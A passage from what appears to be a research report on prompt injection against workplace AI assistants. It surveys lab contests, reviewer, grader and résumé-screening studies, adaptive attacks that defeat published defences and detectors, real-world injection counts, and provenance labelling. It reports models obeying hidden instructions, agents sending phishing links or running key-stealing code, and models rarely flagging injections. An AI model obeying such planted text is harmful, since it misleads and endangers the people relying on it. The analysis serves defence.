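The first phase had about 371,000 attempts. The assistant's search fetched 362,000 of those emails, and 180,000 went undetected by the defences. Only 7,200 made the assistant call its email tool, and 3,000 produced a message with the right address and content. The success rate was therefore below 1%, but the attempts include every failed draft by people who were still learning. For this reason, Abdelnabi and colleagues also report how many of the teams that attempted a task eventually solved it. The table gives their results for the hardest task.

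| Defence | Teams that succeeded against GPT-4o mini | Average attempts before a team's first success |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier trained to spot injections | 60.0% | 55 |
| Spotlighting, which marks outside text and tells the model not to obey it | 52.9% | Not reported |
| TaskTracker, which looks for a shift in the model's internal activity after it reads the email | 44.0% | 165 |
| A second model asked to judge whether the email is an attack | 31.8% | 535 |
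| All of these together | 16.6% | Not reported |

The last column leaves out teams that never succeeded, so it understates the work needed to succeed. Even so, the text classifier, the kind of filter that failed in EchoLeak, was clearly the weakest. Many of the winning emails read like ordinary requests from a colleague. A classifier that looks only at wording has trouble telling them apart from real work email, which is full of instructions.

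Evading a detector also seems to make an attack less effective. Of the emails that the defences caught, 19% would have made the assistant call the tool, compared with 4% of those that got through. In the second phase, the organisers strengthened the defences, and nobody beat the full combination on GPT-4o mini. The organisers changed several things at once, so the result does not show which change helped.

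GPT-4o mini was hardest to attack when it read only two emails. Long threads may be riskier than short ones, but the hostile email's position may also have mattered, because it came last in the two-email task and in the middle of the ten-email task.

### AI reviewers and graders

Much of the research on classifiers concerns AI systems that judge academic papers, after journalists found hidden instructions to AI reviewers in real manuscripts in 2025. As with an office classifier, the person who wrote the text wants a particular score.

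Torrielli, Locci and colleagues (2026) ran 5,600 trials on conference papers for *How to get your paper accepted by an AI reviewer* and found that ChatGPT followed hidden instructions 78% of the time and Gemini 86%. Their later journal article, according to Search Engine Journal, covers 42,000 outputs from 100 papers, with five kinds of instruction in three positions. Instructions to write a positive review, to refuse the task or to send the reviewer to an outside address each worked more than 98% of the time on both systems. The rise from the earlier figures is unexplained, but different instructions or newer versions of the chatbots could account for it.

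*This is an Excellent Paper* (Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly the opposite result from about 40,000 grading trials. Models scored 144 student and research papers from 0 to 10, with and without a hidden demand for full marks. The demand raised scores by an average of 2.6 percentage points across Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Claude's scores hardly changed, while Gemini's rose by more than 10 points when a long, forceful injection appeared early or midway through the longer papers. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, inflated scores by nearly 20 points on average.

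These results are compatible. Torrielli and colleagues checked whether the output followed the hidden instructions, while Wanjura and colleagues measured how far a score moved. The graders also had to mark five criteria separately, which may limit the influence of a single demand more than a free-form review does. The chatbots that Torrielli and colleagues tested may also have been weaker than the newest models in the grading study. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so it is unclear which matters most.

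In *Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection*, Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models on 180 medical manuscripts in mid-2025. They recorded each model's recommendation, then hid a sentence asking for the opposite. The recommendation changed in 608 of 720 cases. When they warned the models to disregard any such sentence, the recommendation still changed in 553 cases. They concluded that warnings do not meaningfully help.

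The detailed results show that the warning worked better against hidden text that turns rejections into acceptances, which is the change a paper's author would want. Of the 77 initial rejections, 58 (75%) became acceptances without the warning and 31 (40%) with it. The models had initially accepted the other 643 of the 720, so most of the test measured how easily hidden text can get a paper rejected. The share of these acceptances that changed fell only from 86% without the warning to 81% with it. Such attacks are a real concern in shared documents, because a rival with edit access may want a proposal to fail. The study never repeated the clean evaluation, so some of the changes may be ordinary variation between runs.

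Hidden text can affect the reasons a model gives as well as its verdict. Choi, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models*, planted flaws in versions of a urology paper and had three small, older models review each version 30 times per condition. A hidden sentence of praise raised acceptance recommendations from 0% to nearly 100% and cut the share of reviews that found every flaw from 18.9% to 8.5%. A person who distrusts the score and reads the explanation would therefore be less likely to learn of every flaw. The study used a single base paper and models that most companies have since replaced.

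*Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (Keuper, 2025) reports acceptance rates of up to 100% with simple injections. Many of the models recommended acceptance more than 95% of the time without them, so a high acceptance rate is weak evidence of an attack's effect unless it is compared with the rate for uninjected papers. School exam scores have more room to rise. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), which used a grading prompt with no protection against injection, injected essays gained an average of 6.43 points on a 27-point scale, and one gained 16.

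### Job applications

*Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (2026) helps separate the effects of instructions and misleading claims by comparing hidden text that instructs the model with hidden text that only describes the candidate. When DeepSeek-V3.2 ranked a pool of mixed quality, an instruction moved a weak candidate up 6.5 places on average, and descriptive text moved one up 3.0 places. With GPT-4o mini, an instruction produced a gain of 2.6 places and descriptive text produced none. When all the résumés were equally good, either kind of text moved a candidate up about four places with DeepSeek.

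Most laboratory attacks use instructions, but *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) found that over 90% of the injections in real résumés were plain data, such as concealed lists of skills. If this data works like the descriptive text in the ranking experiment, laboratory success rates for instructions will often overstate what a typical applicant gains by hiding text.

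Warnings in the prompt seem to help only modestly here too. *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (2025) tested nine models and found that some attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time. For two of the models, a defensive prompt lowered the average success rate by 2.5 to 12.3 percentage points, depending on where in the application the hidden text was.

Researchers have also begun to test subtler attacks and stricter measures of success. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) includes injections that ask the model to accept weaker evidence without telling it what verdict to reach. A recruiter may find these harder to spot because the model's explanation still looks like an assessment of each requirement. *ResumeShield* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if it changed the screening outcome. That is the right measure for an employer, because a two-point increase in score doesn't matter if the applicant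 is still rejected.

### Tool calls and routing

The word "router" can also mean software that picks which language model answers a request. Attacks on these routers mainly change the cost or quality of an answer, so tests of them provide little evidence about whether a support ticket reaches the right team.

Experiments on tool calls are closer to the problem. Chang and colleagues gave an assistant the Enron mailbox, a contact list and tools for sending email and running code. They used ten ordinary questions and repeated each test five times. With their most effective email, GPT-4o sent a phishing link to every contact in 98% of runs, and GPT-4o mini did so in 84%. Attempts to run malicious code succeeded much less often, in 2% of runs with GPT-4o and 22% with GPT-4o mini. A model that refuses an obviously dangerous action may still misuse a routine one, which is a concern for routers because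 nearly all their actions are routine.

GPT-4o ran the malicious code, which stole login keys, more often when a coordinating agent passed work to specialist agents. It did so in 80% of runs. Chang and colleagues suggest that the agent running the code trusted a request from another agent and never saw the email behind it. In the ServiceNow attack, one agent similarly enlisted a more powerful one. But Chang and colleagues had also reworded the attack for the new arrangement, so delegation may not explain the whole increase.

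None of these experiments had a model assign tickets to queues, and there is little direct evidence on that task. A ticket router may well be easier to attack than a tool that sends email. In LLMail-Inject, more than half of the undetected emails that triggered the tool then failed because the address or content was wrong. An attacker who wants a ticket in the "urgent" queue only needs the model to output one word that is already in its list of options. In this respect, the experiments on grading and résumés are probably a better guide to ticket routing than the experiments on tools.

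### Why fixed test sets understate the risk

Many of these tests used a fixed set of attacks. If s(a) is the chance that attack a succeeds, a test with n attacks reports the average:

(1/n) × [s(a₁) + s(a₂) + … + s(aₙ)]

An attacker needs only the attack with the highest s(a) among all those they could write. Suppose a filter stops 99 of 100 known attacks and always misses the other one. The measured success rate is 1%, but an attacker who finds the missed attack can get past the filter every time.

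Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), several of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*, using attacks written for each one. Most of these defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers' automated methods propose an attack, score the result, keep what works and try again. Spotlighting let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's stock attacks, but over 95% of attempts succeeded after this kind of search. The attack success rate against a model trained specifically to resist injections rose from 2% to 96%. Three of the four detectors failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71% of the time.

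In one test, Nasr and colleagues attacked Data Sentinel, a defence that checks whether incoming text has changed the model's task. They wrote text that passed the check and still made a classifier switch between judging a message's sentiment and detecting spam. The model was over 80% accurate at the task they had chosen. Its output was still a short label, as the application expected, so the form of the output would not have looked wrong.

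Nasr and colleagues held a contest with more than 500 participants. The participants collectively beat every scenario in a selected set, while automated search beat 69% of them.

These results are for a strong attacker with ample computing power. In the detector tests, Nasr and colleagues' program could also see the detector's confidence score after each try. A customer who files a support ticket can't see the score and usually can't see the label either. The LLMail-Inject contestants had less information than the program, yet about half the teams still beat spotlighting in the hardest task. The 1% figure is therefore too low for an attacker prepared to practise, and the 95% figure is too high for one who pastes in a line from the internet.

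Newer models' measured resistance to injection also depends on the test. On earlier benchmarks for AI agents, at most 0.2% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5. Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed attacks from their contest, which contestants had written for other models. Of these, 22.8% succeeded against GPT-5, 47% against GPT-5 mini and 58% against the older GPT-4o.

Abdelnabi and colleagues then had GPT-5.4 write 500 new attacks based on techniques from the contest. Ten worked on GPT-5.2 (2%) and 90 on GPT-5.4-mini (18%). GPT-5.2's 2% is not directly comparable with GPT-5's 22.8%, because the attacks were different and nobody revised the ones that failed. GPT-5.4 also did well in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), where hidden instructions raised the score to 8 or higher for only 1.78% of the papers it had rated low. In the same study, the wording of an injection made a huge difference for Gemini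 3 Flash, and the strongest version almost fully controlled its scores. GPT-5.4's low rate with one set of wordings may therefore not hold for another.

All of these models have successors. Gemini 4 Argon's low rate in Gray Swan's tracker fits the pattern that the best recent models resist most simple injections. Small, cheap models do much worse in most of these tests, and a company that has to label every incoming email has an obvious reason to choose one.

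### Whether the reader gets a warning

A manipulated summary does less harm if something prompts the reader to check it. In Forcepoint's test, none of the ten false summaries mentioned the hidden notice or any contradiction with the visible email. To notice the error, a reader would have had to open the original or already know the correct amount.

Models that resist an attack rarely report it. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro mentioned the injection in only 1.4% of Wanjura and colleagues' trials. If an AI grader ignored a student's hidden instruction to give full marks, the teacher would usually not learn of the attempt.

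Asking the model to report hidden recommendations can help, depending on the model. When Tomazini and colleagues did so, Claude Opus 4 reported them in 98.8% of manuscripts, DeepSeek-V3 in 61.1%, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 45.5% and ChatGPT in none. DeepSeek still changed its recommendation 99.4% of the time. An application could show the reader such a report even when the model's recommendation is unreliable, and that may be a better use of a warning prompt than relying on it to make the model resist the injection.

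*The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) gives an example of a partial effect. Howard asked Claude and OpenAI's Codex for worked answers to an algebra quiz with five visible questions, an optional challenge and some hidden text. Both ignored hidden requests to identify themselves, but both solved a hidden sixth problem and mentioned that it wasn't on the printed page. A test that counted only the identification requests would have recorded no successful attack, although the hidden text had changed the answers. Howard ran each condition once per assistant, so the results can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

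None of these four experiments had human readers, so they show how often a reader would have had a warning but not how many people would act on one. A direct test would give office workers a mix of accurate and manipulated summaries, with and without warnings, and count how many opened the original before making a decision.

### From the laboratory to the office

An estimate of the risk to a real workspace can be wrong if it multiplies the chances that the assistant fetches the text, the filter misses it and the model follows its instructions. These chances may not be independent. In the first phase of LLMail-Inject, about 50% of the fetched emails escaped detection and about 11% triggered the email tool. If these outcomes were independent, 5.6% would have done both. Only 2% did, because the emails that evaded the filter were also the ones least likely to steer the model. A company that combined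 one vendor's figure for its filter with another's for its model could overestimate its risk in the same way. It could also underestimate the risk if an attacker found wording that was good at both evading the filter and steering the model.

Model rankings also tend to change with the task and setup. GPT-4o mini was the weakest grader in Wanjura and colleagues' study, but it resisted hidden text in résumés better than DeepSeek-V3.2. In Chang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o was safer than GPT-4o mini when a single agent could run code, but much less safe when several agents shared the work. The position where injected text worked best also differed by model. Gemini 3 Pro was most vulnerable to text in the first half of a long paper, and GPT-4o mini to text at the end.

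The surrounding application can also change the result. Permiso's tests of Copilot suggested that similar injected emails got different responses in Outlook and Teams. Laboratory systems usually lack a commercial product's filters, which inflates attack success rates, but their attackers often get only one try with a stock phrase, which has the opposite effect. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

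A company can learn more by testing its own feature. It could take a few hundred real tickets, add injected text to copies, and run both versions through the prompt, model and filters that the feature normally uses. The clean tickets should go through at least twice, because if the classifier's label changes between runs on 5% of unaltered tickets, an injection that has no effect could appear to work 5% of the time. Staff who know how the filter works should then spend a few days trying to beat it. The test would still not show how many hostile tickets to expect, because that depends on what people send in practice.

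## Attempts observed in real use

People hide text for AI systems in emails, résumés, academic papers and web pages, but there is little evidence of how often it works. According to a May 2026 post by the security company Darktrace, *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email*, prompt injection had only a handful of confirmed victims. The Cline compromise was probably one successful attack. Attempts are easier to find than victims, but most published counts omit how many emails or documents were searched.

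### Emails aimed at a person and an assistant

In October 2026, the email security company Barracuda described a phishing email written for both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the email included a password-protected attachment, a blind spot for traditional security software, along with the password. It also contained hidden text that could make the assistant present the email as legitimate or urgent in a summary. The summary might then lead someone who had overlooked the email to open it.

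The email listed the same public-sector address as sender and recipient, so it looked like internal mail. Microsoft's planned block on external email relies on the sender's domain, so it might not have kept such a message from Copilot.

Barracuda also described an invoice email with hidden text instructing the summarising AI to add an urgent request to change a supplier's payment details. The company did not say how widespread the campaign was, and the magazine mentions no case in which an assistant repeated the hidden text. The email shows that at least one attacker considered AI summaries worth targeting, but not how many do.

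### Harmless filler

Most of the hidden text that security companies find in phishing emails contains no instructions. Bertiger and Wescott, in *Prompt injection attacks don't look like what you're seeing in social media*, describe two examples that their company, Sublime Security, caught in 2026. One phishing email contained hidden text from an Adidas newsletter, and the other contained a hidden scene from a romance novel. The senders apparently hoped that so much harmless text would make an AI filter rate the whole message as safe. This is padding, though Bertiger and Wescott call it indirect prompt injection.

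Wescott told IT Brew that he had seen "a few dozen" unique cases in a single week, without saying how many emails Sublime had scanned. "We did not see it work," he said. Some attempts could have worked without Sublime knowing, because an email that got past its filter would look like ordinary mail unless a customer reported it.

Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) reports a much larger number, more than one million phishing attacks with hidden filler since April, but again gives no total for all the mail examined. Spammers developed the technique to evade older filters, and Barracuda says these attacks are meant to fool both traditional and AI systems, so the figure is not a count of attacks on language models.

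Hidden text does not prove that an email is hostile. Cisco Talos' *Too salty to handle* discusses concealed content in legitimate messages as well as spam. Microsoft (2026) also observed a high-volume phishing campaign that used invisible characters known from prompt injection research, apparently for a purpose other than prompt injection. Counting every email with hidden text as a prompt injection would therefore greatly overestimate how common the attacks are.

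Some phishing emails contain instructions for a model. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* covers a fake Booking.com invoice from September 2025 with hidden text telling an AI scanner to classify it as benign. *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, 2026) describes a more elaborate campaign, in which the attackers added text that imitated browser data and an AI system's own reasoning. They seem to have wanted the scanner to mistake this text for its own notes and overlook the link to a fake login page. Sublime's scanner flagged the emails.

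Sublime still rarely sees explicit instructions. Bertiger and Wescott put them at "less than 1%", though it is unclear whether that is a share of prompt injections or of some larger group of attacks. In June, Scholten and Filar said that attempts of the earlier kind, such as filler, still made up almost all the prompt injections Sublime was seeing.

These emails targeted security scanners, which are classifiers, rather than assistants that can search files or send messages. Bertiger and Wescott describe attacks on mailbox agents as "mostly proof of concept" and expect few real ones until such agents are common. Barracuda's October email may be an early sign of change, but it is a single sample.

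### Résumés

*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* reports a search of 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a recruiting-software company, for hidden text meant to influence screening. The detector first looked for text that was too small or faint to read, then used GPT-5 to judge whether the applicant had hidden it deliberately. It flagged 2,030 résumés, or 1.03%.

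The true share could be lower or higher. Based on manual checks, the researchers estimated that 86.1% of the flagged résumés really contained such text. That would leave about 1,750, or 0.9% of the total. They also checked 100 résumés that two different detectors had passed, and found no hidden text. But if the detectors had missed hidden text in 3% of such résumés, a sample of 100 would still contain none about 5% of the time:

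(1 − 0.03)^100 ≈ 0.05

The check therefore can't rule out a true rate several times higher than 1%.

Only 9.5% of the flagged résumés in one of the study's two datasets, and 4.3% in the other, contained instructions for the model. That is about 140 people, or one applicant in 1,400. Most of the others contained hidden keywords, a trick that predates AI screening and appears in the study's résumés from 2019.

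In the dataset that includes earlier years, 0.6% to 0.8% of résumés were flagged for hidden text until 2023. The share rose to about 1.2% in 2024, then fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025, about the same as before employers widely used language models. The researchers suggest that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise and that a growing fear of getting caught caused the fall, but they did not test either explanation.

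The measured rate of hidden text can depend heavily on the detector. The researchers tried three general-purpose prompt injection detectors on 10,000 résumés, of which 100 contained known hidden text. PromptGuard found five of the 100, and an employer who relied on it would have put the rate at about 0.1%. PromptArmor found seven. Data Sentinel found 87, but its precision was so low that it must have flagged nearly every résumé.

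The study measures how many applicants tried to influence the screening. It doesn't show how many of them got an interview as a result, and laboratory success rates can't supply that number because most come from tests of explicit instructions.

### Academic papers and a court filing

There is no comparable rate for the hidden instructions in academic papers that prompted much of the research on AI reviewers. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) found 18 affected manuscripts on arXiv, a public server for research papers, by searching for typical phrases. The same searches found none on four other servers. Lin calls the 18 "a lower bound, not an incidence estimate", because authors could have hidden instructions in the version they sent to reviewers and removed them before posting the paper. The search would also have missed instructions with unfamiliar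 wording.

Seven of the 18 manuscripts contained the same instruction, which suggests that authors were copying from each other. One author defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who used AI improperly. Lin finds this hard to believe, since someone setting a trap could ask for something harmless and easy to recognise, while these authors asked for praise or acceptance. Nobody has established whether any of the 18 papers received a better review as a result.

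In July 2026, a man representing himself in a lawsuit against a medical group in Connecticut used three-point white type to hide an instruction to AI models in a motion. According to Search Engine Journal, the court noticed that two of his filings had more white space than the others. The court warned him about concealed text, but he hid more text in filings on the morning of the hearing. He later described the original motion as an "audit" of whether the court used AI.

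Judge Walter Spader Jr. sanctioned him on 6 August, writing that the attempt's failure to reach a target "does not excuse its impropriety". This is one known case among an unknown number of filings. The court caught it because someone looked closely at the original documents. A clerk who read only an AI summary would not have seen the white space.

Ordinary businesses also try to influence AI assistants. Search Engine Journal reports that Microsoft found links containing 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries in 60 days of email traffic. Clicking a "Summarize with AI" button opened an assistant with a prompt that included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. These prompts came from the link, as in SearchLeak, not from a document the assistant was reading. The count of distinct prompts does not show how many people received the links or clicked the buttons.

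### The public web

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) reports the largest search, which covered 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and looked for nearly 4,000 known phrases and variants. The researchers checked the matches because many came from articles and tutorials about prompt injection, and found that fewer than half of the Common Crawl matches were real attempts.

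In total, they confirmed about 15,400 prompt injections on 11,700 pages. Dividing this total by 1.2 billion would overstate the rate, because about 3,300 of the injections came from targeted searches of two other databases. Common Crawl alone contained 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or

9,676 / 1,200,000,000 ≈ 1 in 124,000 pages

About 70% of the injections were in parts of a page that browsers don't display, such as technical headers and metadata. Others were in text that the page's design hid, bringing the share that visitors couldn't see to 87%.

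Most of these injections had purposes other than attacking office assistants. Website operators wrote about 80% of those in Common Crawl, often to disrupt programs that copy their content or to forbid AI companies from using it. Only 220, or 1.8%, came from users' comments and posts, the part of the web most like a shared workplace document. Across all three databases, 13 injections were meant to extract secrets or a model's hidden instructions.

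Khodayari and colleagues also tested 100 of the injections by having 13 models summarise the pages in four formats. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Small models did so 8% of the time when they received plain text, because removing the page's formatting also removed clues that the text had been hidden. Workplace software often removes formatting too, so the overall figure may understate the risk for summarisers that use small models. Most of these injections were also intended for web crawlers, and someone attacking a particular company could write one better suited to that target.

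Of the injections Khodayari and colleagues found, 99% directly told the model to replace its task, while more than 90% of those in résumés gave no instruction. This difference is partly due to how the researchers searched. Khodayari and colleagues searched for phrases typical of prompt injections, so they would have missed most hidden lists of skills. The résumé researchers searched for hidden text, so they would have missed an instruction in visible type.

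### Why these rates do not carry over to workspaces

Common Crawl contains few pages that require a login, so it largely misses the places where employees write comments and customers file tickets. Motives for injection also differ there, since a website operator may want to keep AI crawlers away, while a customer may want a refund and an employee may want a rival's proposal to fail. Attempts by employees could be rarer because they usually write under their own names, or more common because a successful attempt could be worth much more to them.

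At the rate for web pages, the company in the earlier example, which receives 10,000 tickets, would expect 0.08 tickets with injected text, or about one in every 124,000. It would expect seven at the rate for instructions in résumés and about 100 at the rate for all hidden text in résumés. The largest estimate is more than 1,000 times the smallest, and there is no good reason to choose any of them for a service desk.

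Trends on the web don't show what is happening inside companies either. Khodayari and colleagues cite a Google analysis that found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025, but the analysis didn't estimate how common they were. Attempts inside companies could have grown faster over the same months or not at all.

### The missing logs

A company can search its own tickets, but it may have too few to learn much. If one ticket in 10,000 contained an injection, staff would have to check about 30,000 randomly chosen tickets to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. A company would also struggle to recognise a wider campaign if the attacker sent each target only one or two messages.

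Only the vendors of workplace platforms can compare activity across many customers. Microsoft and Google already use classifiers to look for injections in what their assistants read, so they could publish how many items they screen and how many they flag. Those numbers would omit attacks like EchoLeak, which got past Microsoft's classifier. To estimate how many attacks get through, a vendor would have to examine a random sample of the items its classifier had passed. It would also need records of what the assistant did after reading each hostile item, because a count of flagged items doesn't show which attempts succeeded.

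Customers have good reason to object if a vendor's staff read their private messages to look for prompt injection. The vendor could instead ask for volunteers, or have software check a sample of messages and show reviewers only the suspicious passages. It could then publish totals without revealing anyone's messages, as Microsoft did with the 50 prompts it found in email links.

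## Recording who wrote each passage

An application can treat a supplier's sentence differently from a manager's only if some program recorded who wrote each one and kept the record until the model ran. The record could be a provenance label, a machine-readable mark on a passage that gives its origin and author. Workplace software already holds much of this information, but it usually stores one author for a whole comment, file or email, even though people often move text from one to another.

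### What platforms record

Google Drive stores an author for every comment but doesn't give outside programs the author's email address or permission ID, an identifier that Drive uses in its sharing settings. It does give them the email addresses of people whom the comment mentions or assigns a task. Programs can identify the author mainly by display name, which two people can share and an outsider may be able to choose. A program that labels comments by display name alone could attribute a guest's comment to a manager. The time of a comment's last change is ambiguous because it also updates when someone changes a reply.

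The passage a comment refers to has no author field of its own, and a program that creates a comment through Google's interface can fill in the quoted text.

A revision history stores earlier versions of a document, usually with the account that saved each one. Comparing two versions shows which sentences someone added between them. If three people typed in that time and the history lists only the last of them, a program can't determine who added which sentence. Some editing programs keep finer records and colour each person's changes on the screen, but they may not pass this detail on to other software.

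Sharing permissions list who may view, comment on or edit a file. They narrow down who could have written a passage but don't identify who did. If the owner lets anyone with the link edit, the permissions barely narrow it down.

An author field can also be wrong after someone else edits the text. On GitHub, people with write access to a repository can edit other people's comments, and the edited comment keeps the original poster's name. Jira does better with tickets, recording the person who reported a problem separately from the account that created the ticket. An employee who types up a customer's phone call can name the customer as the reporter. This separation is important for defending against prompt injection because the person who enters a text is often not its author.

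### What email authentication proves

Email has its own checks on where a message came from:

- **SPF:** a domain publishes a list of servers that may send its mail, and the receiving server checks the sending server against the list.
- **DKIM:** the sending domain signs the body and selected headers of a message, and the receiving server checks the signature with a key that the domain publishes.
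- **DMARC:** the receiving server checks that the domain in the visible "From" line matches one that passed SPF or DKIM, and the domain's owner can ask it to reject mail that fails.
- **ARC:** a mailing list or other intermediary records the results of these checks when a message arrives and signs that record for the next server.

SPF shows only that a permitted server sent the message, and DMARC ties that result or a DKIM signature to the address the reader sees. A valid DKIM signature is good evidence that a domain takes responsibility for a message and that the signed parts haven't changed since signing. It doesn't show that the text is true, and it normally doesn't identify the person who typed it. It also doesn't show who wrote any quoted passages, because they are part of the body and the signature covers them like the rest of the text. ARC adds an intermediary's record of earlier authentication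 results, which is only as reliable as the intermediary.

An attacker who sends mail from a domain they own can pass all of these checks. EchoLeak, for example, required an email from an outsider, but the outsider did not have to impersonate anyone. The checks are more useful against impersonation. If the attacker behind the phishing email that Barracuda described forged its public-sector address, DMARC could have exposed the forgery, provided the domain had published a policy and the receiving server enforced it. If the attacker used a hijacked account, the email could have passed all the checks.

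### How text loses its author

Many ordinary office tasks remove the record of who wrote each passage. For example, exporting a ticket to plain text turns the customer's description and the employee's notes into consecutive paragraphs, because the format has no author field. The exporting program can write the names into the text, but anyone who can edit the file can also write a name there.

When someone copies a paragraph from a customer's email into a project plan, the editor generally records the account that pasted it. The clipboard carries the words and often their formatting, but seldom the author's name. Software can record where pasted text came from. Microsoft's note-taking program OneNote, for example, can add a web page's address beneath text copied from that page. But the address is ordinary text, so it is lost if the next person copies only the paragraph.

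How forwarding obscures authorship depends on whether a person or a server does it. When an employee forwards an outsider's email, the mail program creates a new message with the employee as sender and the outsider's text in the body. The company's domain signs that message, so the outsider's words arrive with a valid internal signature. An automatic forwarder usually keeps the original sender, but its server may not be on the sender's SPF list, and a mailing list that adds a footer breaks the DKIM signature, so a genuine message can fail these checks. ARC was designed for this case, but it only helps if the receiving server trusts the forwarder.

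A correct record of which account wrote a passage may not identify the person if several people share the account, such as one login that five people use to answer support requests. This matters little if the application only has to check that an employee wrote the reply, but it matters more if an outside contractor has the same password or if the company later has to find out who pasted in a hostile passage.

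AI rewriting removes authorship information most thoroughly. Suppose an employee asks an assistant to summarise a thread with a customer, then saves the result on the company's internal website. The page's history lists the employee as its only author. A program could trace a pasted sentence by searching for identical wording, but a summary is worded differently, and one sentence may combine what three people wrote. If the summary paraphrased an instruction from the customer's email, the instruction would appear to come from a colleague.

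Most of these errors credit a passage to the last person who handled it. Inside a company, that person is usually an employee, so the errors tend to give outsiders' text more trust than it deserves. An attacker can exploit this by writing something an employee will want to forward.

### A four-message thread

Suppose Alice and Charlie, from the earlier example, are arranging a delivery with their supplier, Bob. Bob sends the first message, in which he gives a delivery date and tells any AI assistant to mark his invoice as approved. Alice asks Charlie whether the warehouse has room that day. Charlie quotes Bob's whole message and writes underneath that there is room. Alice then confirms the delivery.

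A scheme that labels each message by its sender gets one of the five passages wrong:

| Message | Passage | Label from the message's sender | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Delivery date and instruction | Bob, outside | Bob, outside |
| 2 | Question about the warehouse | Alice, employee | Alice, employee |
| 3 | Quotation of message 1 | Charlie, employee | Bob, outside; inserted by Charlie |
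| 3 | Answer about the warehouse | Charlie, employee | Charlie, employee |
| 4 | Confirmation | Alice, employee | Alice, employee |

The wrong label is on the only passage that contains an injection. If the company's assistant ignores mail from outside, it will drop message 1 but still read Bob's instruction in message 3, under Charlie's name. Many mail programs quote the whole thread in every reply. If all three replies here had done so, Bob's text would have appeared four times, including three under an employee's name.

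To correct the error, a scheme has to store where the quotation in message 3 begins and ends, which earlier message it came from, and, separately, who wrote it and who inserted it. Charlie's mail program can best record this because it inserts the quotation when he clicks "Reply". If the program doesn't, the company's server can search earlier messages for matching text and copy the label from the original.

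Quotation formatting is a poor substitute for a record of who wrote each passage. Bob can type "Alice wrote" above an indented block in his own message. A program that trusted this layout would credit Bob's instruction to Alice, which is worse than having no labels at all. If a supposed quotation doesn't match anything Alice sent, it should keep the label of the message it arrived in.

A match on a few words is weak evidence of copying, because a short phrase such as "sounds good" may occur in dozens of messages. Charlie could also correct the date in the passage he quotes from Bob, which would make him the author of one number in it. The server can split the passage at the edit, or label all of it with both names and give it no more trust than Bob's own writing. If Charlie pastes text from a website that the server has never seen, the server will find no match. It must then either label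 the text as Charlie's, which may be wrong, or label every unmatched paste as unknown, including many harmless notes that he drafted in another program.

### A vocabulary for origins

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, has a general model for such records called PROV. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) describes PROV's three components. Entities are the data, activities are the processes that use and produce it, and agents are the people or systems responsible for those activities. In the thread, Bob's message and Charlie's reply are entities, writing the reply is an activity, and Charlie is the agent. PROV can also record that one entity derives from another, and it treats quotation as a specific kind of derivation.

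The same vocabulary can describe an AI summary. If Alice has an assistant summarise the thread, the four messages are the entities it used, the summary is the entity it produced, and both the assistant and Alice are agents. Such a record would keep the saved summary from looking like Alice's unaided work.

Database researchers distinguish three kinds of provenance, which She and colleagues also set out. Where-provenance is the place a value came from. Why-provenance is the set of source records needed to justify the result. How-provenance is the way those records were combined. Suppose the summary contains the sentence "Delivery is on 14 May, and the warehouse has room." The where-provenance of the date is Bob's message. The why-provenance of the whole sentence also includes Charlie's answer, because nothing else supports the claim about the warehouse.

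How-provenance can be written as a formula in which multiplication joins sources that are needed together and addition separates alternatives. Let b be Bob's message, c Charlie's answer, and d an entry in the company's delivery calendar that independently contains both facts. The sentence then has the provenance

b × c + d

If Bob's message turns out to be false, the company can set b to zero. The formula then reduces to d, so the calendar entry still supports the sentence. Without that entry, the formula would reduce to zero, and the company would know to withdraw the sentence.

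A database can work out such formulas because each step of a query has a fixed definition. A language model keeps no equivalent record of which words in its context led to which words in its answer. The application can instruct the model to cite its sources, but the citations are part of the model's output, so an attacker may be able to influence them. The EchoLeak email did this with instructions that kept Copilot from naming the email as a source.

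The application does know for certain which passages it put into the context. It can therefore label the summary with all of them and trust it only as far as the least trusted one. This rule is safe but crude. If 5% of a company's passages come from outside and each summary draws on 20 of them, chosen independently, the share of summaries with at least one outside passage is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

Nearly two thirds of all summaries would then have an outside label, including many that the outsider's passage didn't affect. A company could avoid some of these labels by having the assistant summarise each person's messages separately, but the assistant would then miss connections between them.

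### Content credentials for text

The labels described so far work inside one company's systems. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, has a standard for provenance records that travel with a file. These records are called content credentials, or manifests in the specification. A manifest contains statements about the file, such as what edits were made to it and which earlier files were used in it. It also contains a hash, a short code calculated from the content that changes if the content does. The software that produces the manifest signs it so that other programs can detect later tampering.

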